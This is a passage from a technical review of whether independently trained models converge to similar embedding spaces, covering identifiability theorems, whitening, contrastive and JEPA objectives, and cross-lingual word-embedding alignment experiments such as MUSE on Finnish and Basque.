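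The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data and fully converged training. Roeder and colleagues found evidence that real models approach this limit. They trained a word-embedding model twice, with two-dimensional embeddings, then fitted a linear map that brought the two sets of points close together. The fit between models improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

A more serious restriction is that both models must predict the same answers from the same inputs. This excludes comparing an English language model with a Spanish one, or a language model with an image model. It even excludes comparing two English models that split text into different tokens. Linear identifiability therefore explains why a repeated training run should give a similar space, but it does not predict convergence across languages or modalities.

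### The same predictions with different neighbours

Predictions alone cannot establish that the linear map between two models' embeddings is a rotation. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y) leaves the dot products unchanged, so every probability stays the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models that differ in this way, and possibly by a shift of all the answer vectors together, are equivalent under the training objective.

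Let A be the matrix that leaves the first coordinate alone and triples the second, and consider three inputs with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others. Applying A changes the embeddings to (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3), so the third now has a cosine of 0.32 with the first and 0.95 with the second. An answer vector such as (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), and its dot product with the third embedding is 5 both before and after the change.

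If either model predicts perfectly, so does the other, but one has a tie where the other has a clear nearest neighbour. The stretch here affects the final embeddings, whereas in the attention example from Yao and colleagues it affected only the keys inside the network. Two models can therefore both reach a perfect loss and still differ in their distances and nearest neighbours.

Whitening each space afterwards removes the stretch by centring the embeddings and rescaling them to have a variance of 1 in every direction. If an invertible linear map relates two spaces, their whitened versions differ only by an orthogonal map, because no other linear map keeps the variance at 1 in every direction. Two perfect copies of a language model would therefore be isomorphic in the strong sense after whitening.

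But whitening also discards information, because it gives a direction in which the items barely differ as much weight as the direction in which they differ most. Nielsen and colleagues mention an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that a similarity measure should ignore only orthogonal maps, partly because the relative sizes of a network's activations matter for the task. On that view, whitening removes some of the differences that the measure should detect.

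### Almost perfect models can still be far apart

Real models never match each other's probabilities exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when two models make nearly equal predictions, their embeddings need not be nearly linear maps of each other. They measure the difference in predictions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

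For example, suppose a model classifies pictures of cats, dogs, lorries and ships. Its four label vectors have length ρ and lie in a plane, spaced 90° apart in that order. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label vector. A second model is identical except that the directions for *dog* and *lorry* are swapped, for both label vectors and embeddings. In the first model, a lorry's embedding is −1 times a cat's. A linear map would preserve that relation, but in the second model the two embeddings are at right angles, so no linear map relates the two spaces.

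If ρ is 3, each model gives the correct label a probability of 0.91, and the divergence between them is 0.13. If ρ is 9, the probability is 0.9998 and the divergence is 0.001. Raising ρ makes the predictions almost identical without changing the picture embeddings.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built on the same principle and compared their embeddings by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the two spaces.

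| Length of label vectors | Divergence between predictions | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

So if each training input has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have dissimilar embeddings.

This does not contradict the linear theorem, which uses the log ratios of all the answers, however improbable. In the four-label example, when the picture shows a cat, the log-probability of *lorry* is 2ρ below that of *cat* in the first model and ρ below it in the second. The gap between these log ratios widens as ρ grows, but it barely affects the divergence because *lorry* has almost no probability in either model. Language models may have the same problem, since often only a few next tokens are plausible.

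Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, which compares log-probabilities directly. For each answer, they divide each model's log-probabilities by a measure of their spread across inputs, then calculate how much the difference between the two models varies from input to input. They repeat this with inputs and answers swapped. The distance is the largest of these values, along with two lightly weighted terms that make it a proper metric. Improbable answers count as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

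The guarantee is weak in practice. It rules out nothing unless ε is below 0.25 in two dimensions, or below 0.0005 in 1,000 dimensions. It also requires diversity to hold for a label set that includes all but one class.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The embeddings had only two dimensions. Each category formed a cluster, and trucks were always next to automobiles, but the cluster on the other side of trucks was ships in one run and horses in another. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between them was 0.55.

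These results show that equal performance does not guarantee similar embeddings, but they are weaker evidence about nearly optimal models. A loss of 1.19 is far from perfect, since guessing among ten categories gives 2.30, and the divergence between the two models was about 1.13. Ten clusters also have little room in two dimensions, which may make rearrangements more likely than in a larger space.

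A second experiment gave more support to convergence. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points on a plane by their angle, using 20 random starts for each of five widths from 16 to 256 units, and kept the models with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks were closer together on the new distance, with less variation between runs, and their embeddings were more similar. This agrees with the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. However, the task was artificial and used two-dimensional embeddings, and no theorem yet explains why width should help.

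### Contrastive learners and mutual information

The stretching matrix A can leave every dot product unchanged because inputs and answers have separate vectors, so one set can grow while the other shrinks. If the same encoder produces both vectors in every dot product, A must equal (Aᵀ)⁻¹, which only orthogonal matrices do. Contrastive learners can use a single encoder in this way, which is why Huh and colleagues could argue for agreement up to a rotation.

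Their idealised learner has to distinguish positive pairs, which are two observations close together in time, from negative pairs, which are two observations drawn independently. It uses the dot product f(a) · f(b) as its estimate of the log odds that a pair is positive.

With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate:

log [P(positive | a, b) / P(negative | a, b)] = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

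The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, so this is the value that the dot product should take.

Other versions of the objective add a term c(a) that may depend on the first observation. But swapping a and b changes neither the dot product nor the mutual information, so c(a) must equal c(b) for every pair. The term is therefore a single constant. If each event has exactly one image and one text, both encoders must then reproduce the same table of values.

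Vectors with the required dot products may not exist, because not every table of numbers is a table of dot products. Huh and colleagues show that they do exist if the world is smooth enough. The encoder also needs enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. With a few hundred, it can usually only approximate a table with millions of entries.

The assumption of one text per event is harder to defend. Suppose that pictures of red apples occur near pictures of autumn leaves four times as often as they would by chance, and pictures of green apples half as often. An ideal image encoder gives these pairs dot products of 1.39 and −0.69, plus its constant. If the two kinds of apple are equally common and captions call both "an apple", the text encoder has one item instead of two, and it occurs near autumn leaves 2.25 times as often as it would by chance, which gives a dot product of 0.81. No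 rotation can turn this single value into two, and more captions of the same kind would not help.

Huh and colleagues tested a case where the assumption is easier to meet, because colour words are unusually close to what they describe. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images, and separately by their embeddings in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard layout of how people perceive colours.

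The argument also depends on the choice of positive pairs. Many image encoders are trained on two crops of a single photograph rather than two successive moments. Two encoders trained on different kinds of pairs would have different tables to reproduce, even if images and texts corresponded perfectly.

### When the same pairs guarantee a rotation

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, base a proof on the choice of pairs. Like *Social-JEPA*, they study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). In their version, the model predicts that the two embeddings of a positive pair are equal. An encoder could achieve this by giving every input the same vector, so the objective also includes a term to keep the embeddings spread out.

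The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of hidden states. Each modality shows every state in its own way, and no two states look the same in any modality. All the encoders draw their positive pairs from the same distribution over pairs of states. An image encoder and a text encoder can then both be written as functions of the state, which makes their training objectives identical. If the solution is unique up to a rotation or reflection, the two embedding spaces must be isomorphic in the orthogonal sense.

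Whether the solution is unique depends on the training objective. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for encoders that minimise the squared distance between positive pairs while keeping their embeddings whitened. Such an encoder learns the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records how often each pair of states occurs as a positive pair. The solution is unique if the last eigenvalue that the encoder has room for differs from the next one.

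To see why the gap matters, suppose a world has four equally common states: *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *lorry*. In positive pairs, each state appears with itself 50% of the time, with the other member of its category 40% of the time, and with each of the other two states 5% of the time. Centring rules out the constant solution, and the matrix's remaining eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Dimensions | What the encoder learns | Unique up to a rotation? |
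|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animals against vehicles | Yes |
| 2 | Animals against vehicles, plus one direction chosen from a tie | No |
| 3 | All three directions | Yes |

With two dimensions, one run may separate *cat* from *dog* and leave *car* and *lorry* in the same place, while another run does the opposite. With three dimensions, the solution is unique but uninformative, because whitening puts any four equally common states at equal distances from one another, whatever the positive pairs are. Real encoders avoid this extreme because they have far fewer dimensions than there are scenes to represent. But the example shows that agreement up to a rotation means less when the objective imposes part of the geometry.

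If two modalities have different positive pairs, the error after the best rotation is at most a constant times the difference between their matrices, divided by the gap. The bound is loose. In 300 simulated worlds, the error never exceeded 18% of it.

Real training breaks the theorem's main conditions. A caption does not determine everything in a photograph, and the usual positive pairs are pieces of one observation, such as two crops of a picture or two spans of a sentence. Two spans share the sentence's wording as well as its subject, so an encoder trained on them may use some dimensions for wording, which no rotation can match to anything in an image. Balestriero and LeCun prove that each dimension used this way adds at least 2 to the squared error.

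They tested this on photographs with five captions each, using 32 dimensions of several text encoders. They estimated how much of each embedding depended on the scene rather than the caption's wording, calculated the smallest error possible given that estimate, and compared it with the actual error between each text encoder and the image model DINOv2. Two unrelated whitened spaces would have an error of 64.

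| How the text encoder learned | Share explained by the scene | Smallest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different captions of one image | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Parts of one caption | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The encoders rank as the theory predicts. But even the best encoder's error is more than half that of an unrelated encoder, and caption wording accounts for only part of it. Training on different captions of the same image also requires knowing which captions belong together. That is a kind of paired information, though it doesn't link text to images.

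The rotation theorem does not extend to ordinary language models. Balestriero and LeCun prove that next-token prediction fixes the embeddings at best up to an invertible linear map, in agreement with Roeder and colleagues. For the experiments on their own models, Balestriero and LeCun use an objective that pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a particular bell-shaped form. They assume, without proof, that the solutions to this objective are unique up to a rotation.

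### Layers that lie deeper in the network

The linear theorem covers only the last embedding before the output. Researchers often take embeddings from earlier layers, which are separated from the output by several nonlinear steps. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) shows that these layers can be nearly identifiable up to a rigid map, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift.

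The idea is easiest to follow for an autoencoder, which compresses an input into an embedding and then reconstructs the input with a decoder. If two training runs produce identical reconstructions and both decoders preserve distances, the distance between the embeddings of any two inputs equals the distance between their reconstructions, so it is the same in both runs. Because these distances match, a rigid map takes one run's embeddings to the other's.

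Decoders do distort distances. If a decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, Nelson and colleagues prove that the error under the best rigid map is at most C√(2L + L²), where C does not depend on the model. The square root makes the bound rise quickly:

| Greatest distortion of small distances | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 C |
| 10% | 0.46 C |
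| 100% | 1.73 C |

To test the prediction, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and varied an activation function that limits how much the decoder can distort distances. Pairs with less distortion had more similar embeddings. The distortion is difficult to measure in large models. Some common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but they don't guarantee that a given model has a small L. The theorem also requires both runs to reach an exact optimum and to have identifiable outputs.

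Results for larger models are mixed. Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of models from separate training runs and expressed the average error as a share of the embedding space's diameter. For two 160-million-parameter language models, the error was 0.150 under the best rigid map with rescaling and 0.131 under the best linear map. For two image classifiers, it was 0.206 and 0.175. The best linear map always fits at least as well because it has more freedom, so these small improvements suggest that linear distortion was not the main difference between the models. For two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, the error fell from 0.109 to 0.036, so much of their mismatch was linear distortion, even though the theorem for such models concerns rigid maps.

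Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that discussions of convergence often treat as one. Embeddings are statistically identifiable if they agree across separate training runs, and structurally identifiable if they recover the hidden factors that produced the data. Structural identifiability also requires further assumptions, in particular that the process linking the hidden factors to the data barely distorts distances. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims something like both properties.

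### A preference that comes from training noise

The training procedure might select one geometry among many that fit equally well. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this can happen in deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. In their setup, fixed matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of a larger network.

Most optimal solutions in these networks are not aligned with each other. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by that matrix's inverse leaves the output unchanged but changes the embedding between them, just as the matrix A did for prediction models. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, updates the network using small random batches of data. To a first approximation, the random variation between batches acts like an added penalty on the average squared size of the gradient.

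A network with one weight per layer shows how the penalty selects a solution. If the best fit requires w₁w₂ = 6, the weights 6 and 1 achieve it, and so do 2 and 3. Because the labels contain noise, the gradients from individual examples are not zero even at the best fit, and their average squared size is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second, and it reaches its minimum of 12 when both weights are √6 or both are −√6. The penalty therefore removes the freedom to scale one layer up and the next down.

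For full matrices, Ziyin and Chuang prove that the same penalty aligns every layer of one network with every layer of another, up to rotation and scale. The two networks may have different depths and widths, and an invertible matrix may transform the inputs of either one. The first layer in effect whitens the data, and the middle layers only rotate the result. This explanation differs from the three pressures that Huh and colleagues describe. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so neither greater capacity nor more tasks would favour one of them.

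The proof concerns the minima of the approximate objective as the step size goes to zero. It does not show that a training run reaches them, and the alignment is fragile. Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break it:

- Weight decay balances the sizes of the layers and not the sizes of their gradients. The two balances coincide with one weight per layer but generally conflict in larger networks.
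- Training with infinitely small steps and no noise preserves some differences between neighbouring layers from the random start, so separate runs end in different places.
- Transforming the labels changes the solution, although transforming the inputs does not.
- A run may stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum.
- One network's data may contain features that are missing from the other's.
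- The aligned solution may lie where the loss surface is too steep for the step size, so that training cannot settle there.

Weight decay alone puts many standard training runs outside the theorem. The result for labels is a problem for claims about different modalities, since image and language models usually have different prediction targets as well as different inputs. Ziyin and Chuang describe that result as a prediction that experiments have not yet confirmed. The proof also requires the errors that remain at the best fit to be independent of the input. Language does not meet this requirement, because the next word is almost certain after some phrases and very uncertain after others.

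## Word embeddings across languages and the effect of training data

Researchers have compared the word embeddings of different languages since 2013, making these comparisons the longest series of tests of the hypothesis. Many pairs match badly, and there are two main explanations. One language may have too little training text, or the two may organise words so differently that more text would not help. These explanations are hard to tell apart because, as Vulić and colleagues point out, the languages least like English often also have the least text.

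If scarce training text causes the mismatch, Spanish embeddings trained on as little text as Basque has should match English badly, and Spanish and Basque should match English equally well when trained on equal amounts. If differences between the languages cause it, one should still match English better than the other when the amounts are equal.

### Mapping with and without a dictionary

Mikolov and colleagues fitted an unrestricted linear map to translation pairs. In 2015 Xing and colleagues got better translations by scaling all vectors to the same length and allowing only orthogonal maps, which made finding the map a Procrustes problem. An orthogonal map can never fit the training pairs better than the best linear map, so if it does better on new words, the unrestricted map was probably fitting noise in the training pairs.

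*How to (Properly) Evaluate Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (Glavaš, Litschko et al., 2019) compares methods for aligning word embeddings on all 28 pairings of eight languages. Each word's score is 1 divided by the rank of its correct translation among its nearest neighbours, so a translation ranked second scores 0.5. With 5,000 training pairs, the orthogonal map averaged 0.405 and canonical correlation analysis, which may stretch both spaces, averaged 0.400. A method that drops the orthogonality requirement and trains directly on ranking the translations averaged 0.437. A rotation is therefore a good approximation to the best linear map between these languages, but probably not an exact one.

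In 2018 Conneau and colleagues published a method called MUSE, which needs no dictionary. It has four steps:

1. Train word vectors separately for each language with fastText, a version of skip-gram that also learns vectors for fragments of words.
2. Train the map W against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors, and W learns to make the two sets hard to tell apart.
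3. Use W to translate frequent words, keep the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours, and fit an orthogonal map to them. The new map can supply pairs for another round.
4. Look up translations with a score that corrects for hubs, which are words that lie close to a great many others.

The corrected score for a source word x and a candidate translation y is

2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is the average cosine between a vector and its nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose that *gato* has a cosine of 0.60 with the mapped vector for *cat* and an average of 0.40 with its English neighbours, while a hub word has a cosine of 0.65 and an average of 0.60. Leaving out r(Wx), which is the same for both, *gato* scores 0.80 and the hub 0.70, so *gato* wins despite its lower cosine.

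MUSE aligns two embedding spaces without a bilingual dictionary, so it can succeed only if the spaces have similar shapes. In tests by Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, it ranked a correct Spanish translation first for 82% of English words.

### Why MUSE failed on Finnish

Results on the same tests were much worse for some other languages. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić compared MUSE with a simple alternative that fits an orthogonal map to words with the same spelling in both languages. The table gives the percentage of words whose first suggested translation was correct.

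| Language pair | MUSE | Map fitted to identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 |

Søgaard and colleagues suspected that differences in grammar caused MUSE to fail between English and either Finnish or Estonian. Finnish and Estonian each have more than ten grammatical cases, so one English noun corresponds to many word forms. MUSE worked between Finnish and Estonian, which have similar grammars.

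They also considered whether Finnish did worse than Spanish because it had less training data. Their Finnish Wikipedia had about 12 million words and their Spanish one 363 million. They retrained the Finnish embeddings on 1.7 billion words from the web, but MUSE still found no correct translations. They concluded that the amount of data could not explain the difference.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new Finnish text came from the web while the standard English text came from Wikipedia, and the paper's own results show that MUSE fails when texts differ in this way. Its accuracy fell almost to zero when the English and Spanish texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. It also fell to zero when the English vectors were trained with skip-gram and the Spanish vectors with a related method that predicts a word from its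 neighbours. Poor Spanish vectors don't explain that failure, because they did about as well as skip-gram vectors on Spanish tests of word similarity.

A score near zero may also mean only that MUSE failed to find a good map. The map fitted to identically spelled words translated 28% of the Finnish test words, so a partly successful map existed. About one in ten random starts brought MUSE's results for Finnish, Estonian and Greek up to the level of its Turkish results. Using fewer dimensions raised the Finnish score to 15%. Glavaš and colleagues later found that MUSE succeeded on only 13 of their 28 language pairs, while VecMap, another dictionary-free method, succeeded on all 28, including the pairs with Finnish.

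VecMap finds tentative initial word pairs by comparing each word's similarities to the other words in its own language. It averaged 0.375, not far below the 0.405 of the orthogonal map with 5,000 known pairs. The shapes of these spaces therefore contain enough information to recover much of a dictionary, even for distant languages.

Finnish may still match English less well than Spanish does. With identically spelled words as a guide, Spanish scored about three times as high as Finnish, though it also had thirty times as much text. When Søgaard and colleagues cut the English and Spanish Wikipedias to 1.1 million sentences each, MUSE's accuracy fell from 81% to 47%, so a shortage of text can lower accuracy even for a pair of languages that otherwise aligns well.

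In 2019, Ormazabal and colleagues examined whether separate training was part of the problem. They compared word vectors trained separately for each language and then mapped with vectors that a single model learned for both languages from matching sentences. According to Marchisio and colleagues, the jointly trained vectors were more isomorphic and gave better translations. Differences between languages therefore can't be the only reason separately trained spaces match badly. However, joint training passes information from one language to the other, so this result doesn't show that the two spaces would have matched if trained independently.

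### Three measures of isomorphism

Translation accuracy depends on the mapping method as well as on the spaces, which is why researchers also try to measure isomorphism directly.

Eigenvector similarity begins by linking each word to its nearest neighbours in its own language. Let A be a table with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal matrix that gives each word's number of links. The matrix D − A is the graph's Laplacian, and its eigenvalues summarise the graph's overall shape. For each language, researchers count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach 90% of their total. If k is the smaller of the two counts, the score is

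Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + (λₖ − μₖ)²

where λ and μ are the two languages' eigenvalues in descending order. Despite the name, a lower score means greater similarity.

For example, suppose one language links *kitten*, *cat*, *dog* and *puppy* in a chain. The eigenvalues are 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0. In another language, *cat* is linked to the other three words, which have no links to each other, and the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1 and 0. Reaching 90% takes two eigenvalues in the first language and three in the second, so k is 2 and the score is 0.34 + 1, or 1.34. If the second language instead had a chain in the order *dog*, *kitten*, *puppy*, *cat*, all four words would have the wrong neighbours, but the score would be a perfect 0 because it compares shapes and ignores which word is which.

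Gromov-Hausdorff distance has the same limitation, since a word's nearest point in the other space doesn't have to be its translation. It also measures only the largest gap left after the best rotation or reflection, so a single outlying word can determine the result.

Relational similarity does use the translations, because it correlates the cosines of matching word pairs in the two languages. If the pairs *dog*/*cat*, *cat*/*car* and *dog*/*car* have cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in one language, and their translations have cosines of 0, 0.8 and 0.6 in the other, the correlation is −0.5. Vulić and colleagues write that they correlate "sorted lists". If that meant sorting each list by size, both lists would be 0.8, 0.6, 0 and the correlation would be 1. Marchisio and colleagues keep the pairs matched in their definition, and sort by size only in a variant that doesn't need a dictionary.

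The three measures can give conflicting results. Vulić and colleagues computed all of them for fully trained embeddings of English and Spanish, two languages with large Wikipedias. They also measured translation by mean reciprocal rank, as in the comparison of 28 language pairs above.

| Measure | Frequent words | Medium words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation score, 5,000 training pairs | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.658 |
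| Relational similarity (1 is perfect) | 0.652 | 0.633 | 0.559 |
| Eigenvector similarity (0 is perfect) | 4.86 | 6.32 | 10.95 |
| Gromov-Hausdorff distance (0 is perfect) | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.205 |

Relational and eigenvector similarity both suggest that frequent words match best, but Gromov-Hausdorff distance suggests the opposite. Even for this well-resourced pair, relational similarity is only about 0.65, which is enough to find most translations but far from isomorphism in the orthogonal sense.

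### Giving Spanish the resources of a smaller language

In 2020 the same three researchers again studied the effect of scarce training data. They could not enlarge a small Wikipedia such as the Basque one, so they drew random samples of Spanish Wikipedia sentences, comparable in size to the Wikipedias of other languages. They trained fastText on each sample and mapped the resulting embeddings to an English space trained on the full English Wikipedia.

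| Spanish sentences | Words and punctuation marks | Wikipedias of comparable size |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.3 million | Amharic, Yoruba, Khmer |
| 200,000 | 5.4 million | Burmese, Nepali, Irish |
| 1 million | 26.8 million | Armenian, Uzbek, Latvian |
| 10 million | 268.3 million | Catalan, Ukrainian |

The test dictionary contained 900 English words with hand-checked translations, divided equally among frequent, moderately frequent and rare words. It excluded names, which are over-represented in many test sets.

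More text gave better translations and higher relational similarity. Translation quality for frequent words levelled off between 1 and 2 million sentences, but medium and rare words needed about 10 million. The overall pattern was the same for Arabic, which changes the vowels inside a word to change its meaning, and for Japanese, which adds strings of endings. Across many languages, the size of a language's Wikipedia correlated at 0.72 with how well English words could be mapped to that language.

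These results show that a lack of training data can by itself make two languages' embeddings match badly, but not that it is the usual cause. Embeddings trained on a small sample of Spanish would probably match badly whether or not other factors also make Basque hard to match.

Vulić and colleagues also varied the duration of training. They saved copies of the Spanish space at intervals and mapped each copy to the finished English one. Translation scores and relational similarity rose throughout, without a clear sign of levelling off, and the results for Arabic and Japanese were similar. The pattern is less clear for the other two measures. The following scores are for scaled and centred vectors.

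| Spanish words processed, counting repeats | Eigenvector similarity, frequent words | Eigenvector similarity, rare words | Gromov-Hausdorff, frequent words | Gromov-Hausdorff, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6.46 | 5.88 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 4.69 | 5.90 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 6 billion | 6.96 | 8.22 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Gromov-Hausdorff distance improved by the end of training, but eigenvector similarity did not, and it got worse for rare words. Support for the claim that longer training makes embedding spaces more isomorphic therefore depends on the measure, and is clearest for relational similarity.

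Relational similarity keeps rising after translation scores and training loss level off. Vulić and colleagues suggest that random variation between training batches may carry the weights into broad regions of good solutions, where spaces may be more alike. Ziyin and Chuang's later proof for deep linear networks relies on a similar effect, but this explanation remains a conjecture for word vectors.

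### Matching English with English

In a control experiment without language differences, Vulić and colleagues mapped an English space trained on a small sample to one trained on the whole Wikipedia, and tested whether each word's nearest neighbour was the same word. If language differences were the only obstacle, the score should have been perfect at every sample size.

The match between the embedding spaces became perfect only with about 1 million training sentences for frequent words and 5 million for infrequent ones. In the experiment that varied training duration, it took 400 million and 600 million processed words, respectively. Most low-resource languages have Wikipedias smaller than these training sets. Yoruba and English spaces would therefore match badly even if the two languages were structurally identical.

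The control probably underestimates how much text independent spaces would need, because the small English sample was part of the full Wikipedia and both spaces learned from some of the same sentences. A perfect score shows that each test word is mapped closer to its own vector in the other space than to any other word's. This can happen even when many distances between words differ across the two spaces, so a perfect score doesn't prove that they are isomorphic.

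Comparing the English control with Spanish gives some support to the idea that language differences matter. With enough text, English-to-English matching was perfect on the test words, but the translation score for fully trained English and Spanish stayed between 0.66 and 0.78. Differences between the languages could explain the lower score, but so could the test. Each word in the English task has exactly one right answer. When a Spanish word has several good translations, the test may mark a good one wrong because the dictionary lists only one, even if the two spaces match exactly.

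### What closes the Basque gap

The most direct test of the two explanations compares languages with equal resources. Vulić and colleagues chose Basque, Galician and Quechua because speakers of these languages live in the same regions as Spanish speakers, so their Wikipedias should cover similar topics. They compared each language with Spanish, first using the full Wikipedias, then random samples of equal size, then equal samples from articles that exist in both languages. Finally, they also lemmatised the text, replacing inflected words with their dictionary forms. The scores measure how well each language mapped to English.

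| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Gap | Basque as a share of Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 | 62% |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 | 62% |
| Equal samples, same articles | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 | 63% |
| Same articles, lemmatised | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 | 76% |

The paper's main result is that the gap fell from 0.291 to 0.129. Vulić and colleagues conclude that unequal resources account for a large part of the difference between languages. For Basque, however, equalising the amount of text reduced the gap by only 0.040, about a seventh of the original, and matching the articles reduced it by another 0.008. Basque scored 62% or 63% of the Spanish figure at all three stages.

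Most of the reduction came from lemmatisation, which is unrelated to scarcity. Lemmatisation narrowed the gap because the Spanish score fell by 0.130, while the Basque score fell by only 0.016. If Basque endings were the obstacle, one would expect removing them to improve Basque's match with English.

The original interpretation is defensible if lemmatisation harms every language by discarding information and introducing errors, but also helps languages whose endings make them hard to match. If it harmed Basque as much as Spanish, removing the endings must have helped Basque by about 0.114. But the harm varies between comparisons, and lemmatisation lowered the Spanish score by only 0.050 in the comparison with Galician, which used larger samples. Lemmatisation software also differs in quality between languages. The Basque result therefore doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from endings,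 and it gives little support to scarcity as the main cause.

The last column shows how far the second language's score still falls below the first's, as a share of the first language's score.

| Comparison | Gap, full Wikipedias | Gap, all controls | Scores, all controls | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Basque | 0.291 | 0.129 | 0.533 and 0.404 | 24% |
| Spanish and Quechua | 0.506 | 0.011 | 0.052 and 0.041 | 21% |
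| Spanish and Galician | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.619 and 0.596 | 4% |
| Bengali and Tamil | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.152 and 0.121 | 20% |

The gap between Quechua and Spanish almost vanishes, but only because both scores are close to zero. The samples contained just 409,000 words, less than a third of the 1.3 million in the 50,000-sentence Spanish sample. A word scores 0.05 when its correct translation is twentieth on the list. Spanish also fails with so little text, so the shortage is enough to explain why Quechua fails. The experiment cannot show whether Quechua would match English if it had as much text as Spanish.

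Galician provides the best evidence for the scarcity explanation. With equal amounts of text, Galician and Spanish scored 0.663 and 0.680, so the gap nearly closed while both languages still matched English well. But Galician is closely related to Spanish and the original gap was small, so the result is only weak evidence about more distant languages.

In their introduction, Vulić and colleagues report no substantial difference between Bengali and Tamil after the controls. A gap of 0.031 is small in absolute terms, but Tamil still scores 20% below Bengali, which is close to the 24% for Basque. Lemmatisation again narrows the gap mainly by lowering the higher score, from 0.196 to 0.152. It would be more consistent to treat Basque and Tamil alike and say that a moderate difference remains in both cases. (Bengali and Urdu were nearly level from the start, so there was no gap to explain.)

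### Text about the same things

Two languages may have equally large corpora that discuss different subjects. Cserháti and Berend (2021), in *Identifying the Importance of Content Overlap for Better Cross-lingual Embedding Mappings*, tested whether this matters. For each pair of 11 European languages, they built three kinds of training text, from largest to smallest: the full Wikipedias, only the articles linked between the two languages, and only parallel sentences. They fitted 990 maps, using three mapping methods in both directions of translation.

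Large corpora were neither necessary nor sufficient for high scores. Some of the best scores came from Danish and Norwegian parallel sentences with fewer than 10 million words, although the largest corpora had about a billion. With the full Wikipedias, Spanish scored higher than English when paired with other languages. Cserháti and Berend think this is because the English Wikipedia covers many subjects that the others lack. Restricting the text to linked articles reduced the Spanish advantage, which fits this explanation.

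They also ran controls within English, Spanish and Hungarian. For each language, they trained pairs of embedding spaces on equal-sized samples that shared 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their text, then mapped one space onto the other. Accuracy rose at least as much with overlap as with sample size. It was already very high with no shared text, perhaps because separate articles often cover similar subjects. The 2020 English-to-English test lacked this comparison because its samples always overlapped. The controls suggest that shared sentences raise the scores but that spaces can match closely without them.

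This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Basque experiment, where matching the articles made almost no difference. The researchers matched the Spanish articles to the Basque ones, then mapped both languages to the full English Wikipedia. That made the comparison between Spanish and Basque fairer without necessarily giving either language more in common with English.

Cserháti and Berend found that corpus size and similarity usually predicted translation accuracy better than six measures of isomorphism did. For maps between full Wikipedias fitted with VecMap, the corpus properties explained 77% of the variation in accuracy and the isomorphism measures 72%. They infer that corpus similarity matters more than language similarity, or at least contains the same information. Their measures don't fully separate the two, because one of them is the share of word forms that appear in both corpora,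 and related languages have more word forms in common. A high value for Danish and Norwegian reflects both the content of the text and the closeness of the languages.

In the limit version of the hypothesis, "enough data" has to mean that the two bodies of text are large and also come to cover the same subjects in similar proportions. If the English corpus grows by adding subjects that no Basque text discusses, the English and Basque spaces may become less similar despite the additional data.

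### Training spaces to be isomorphic

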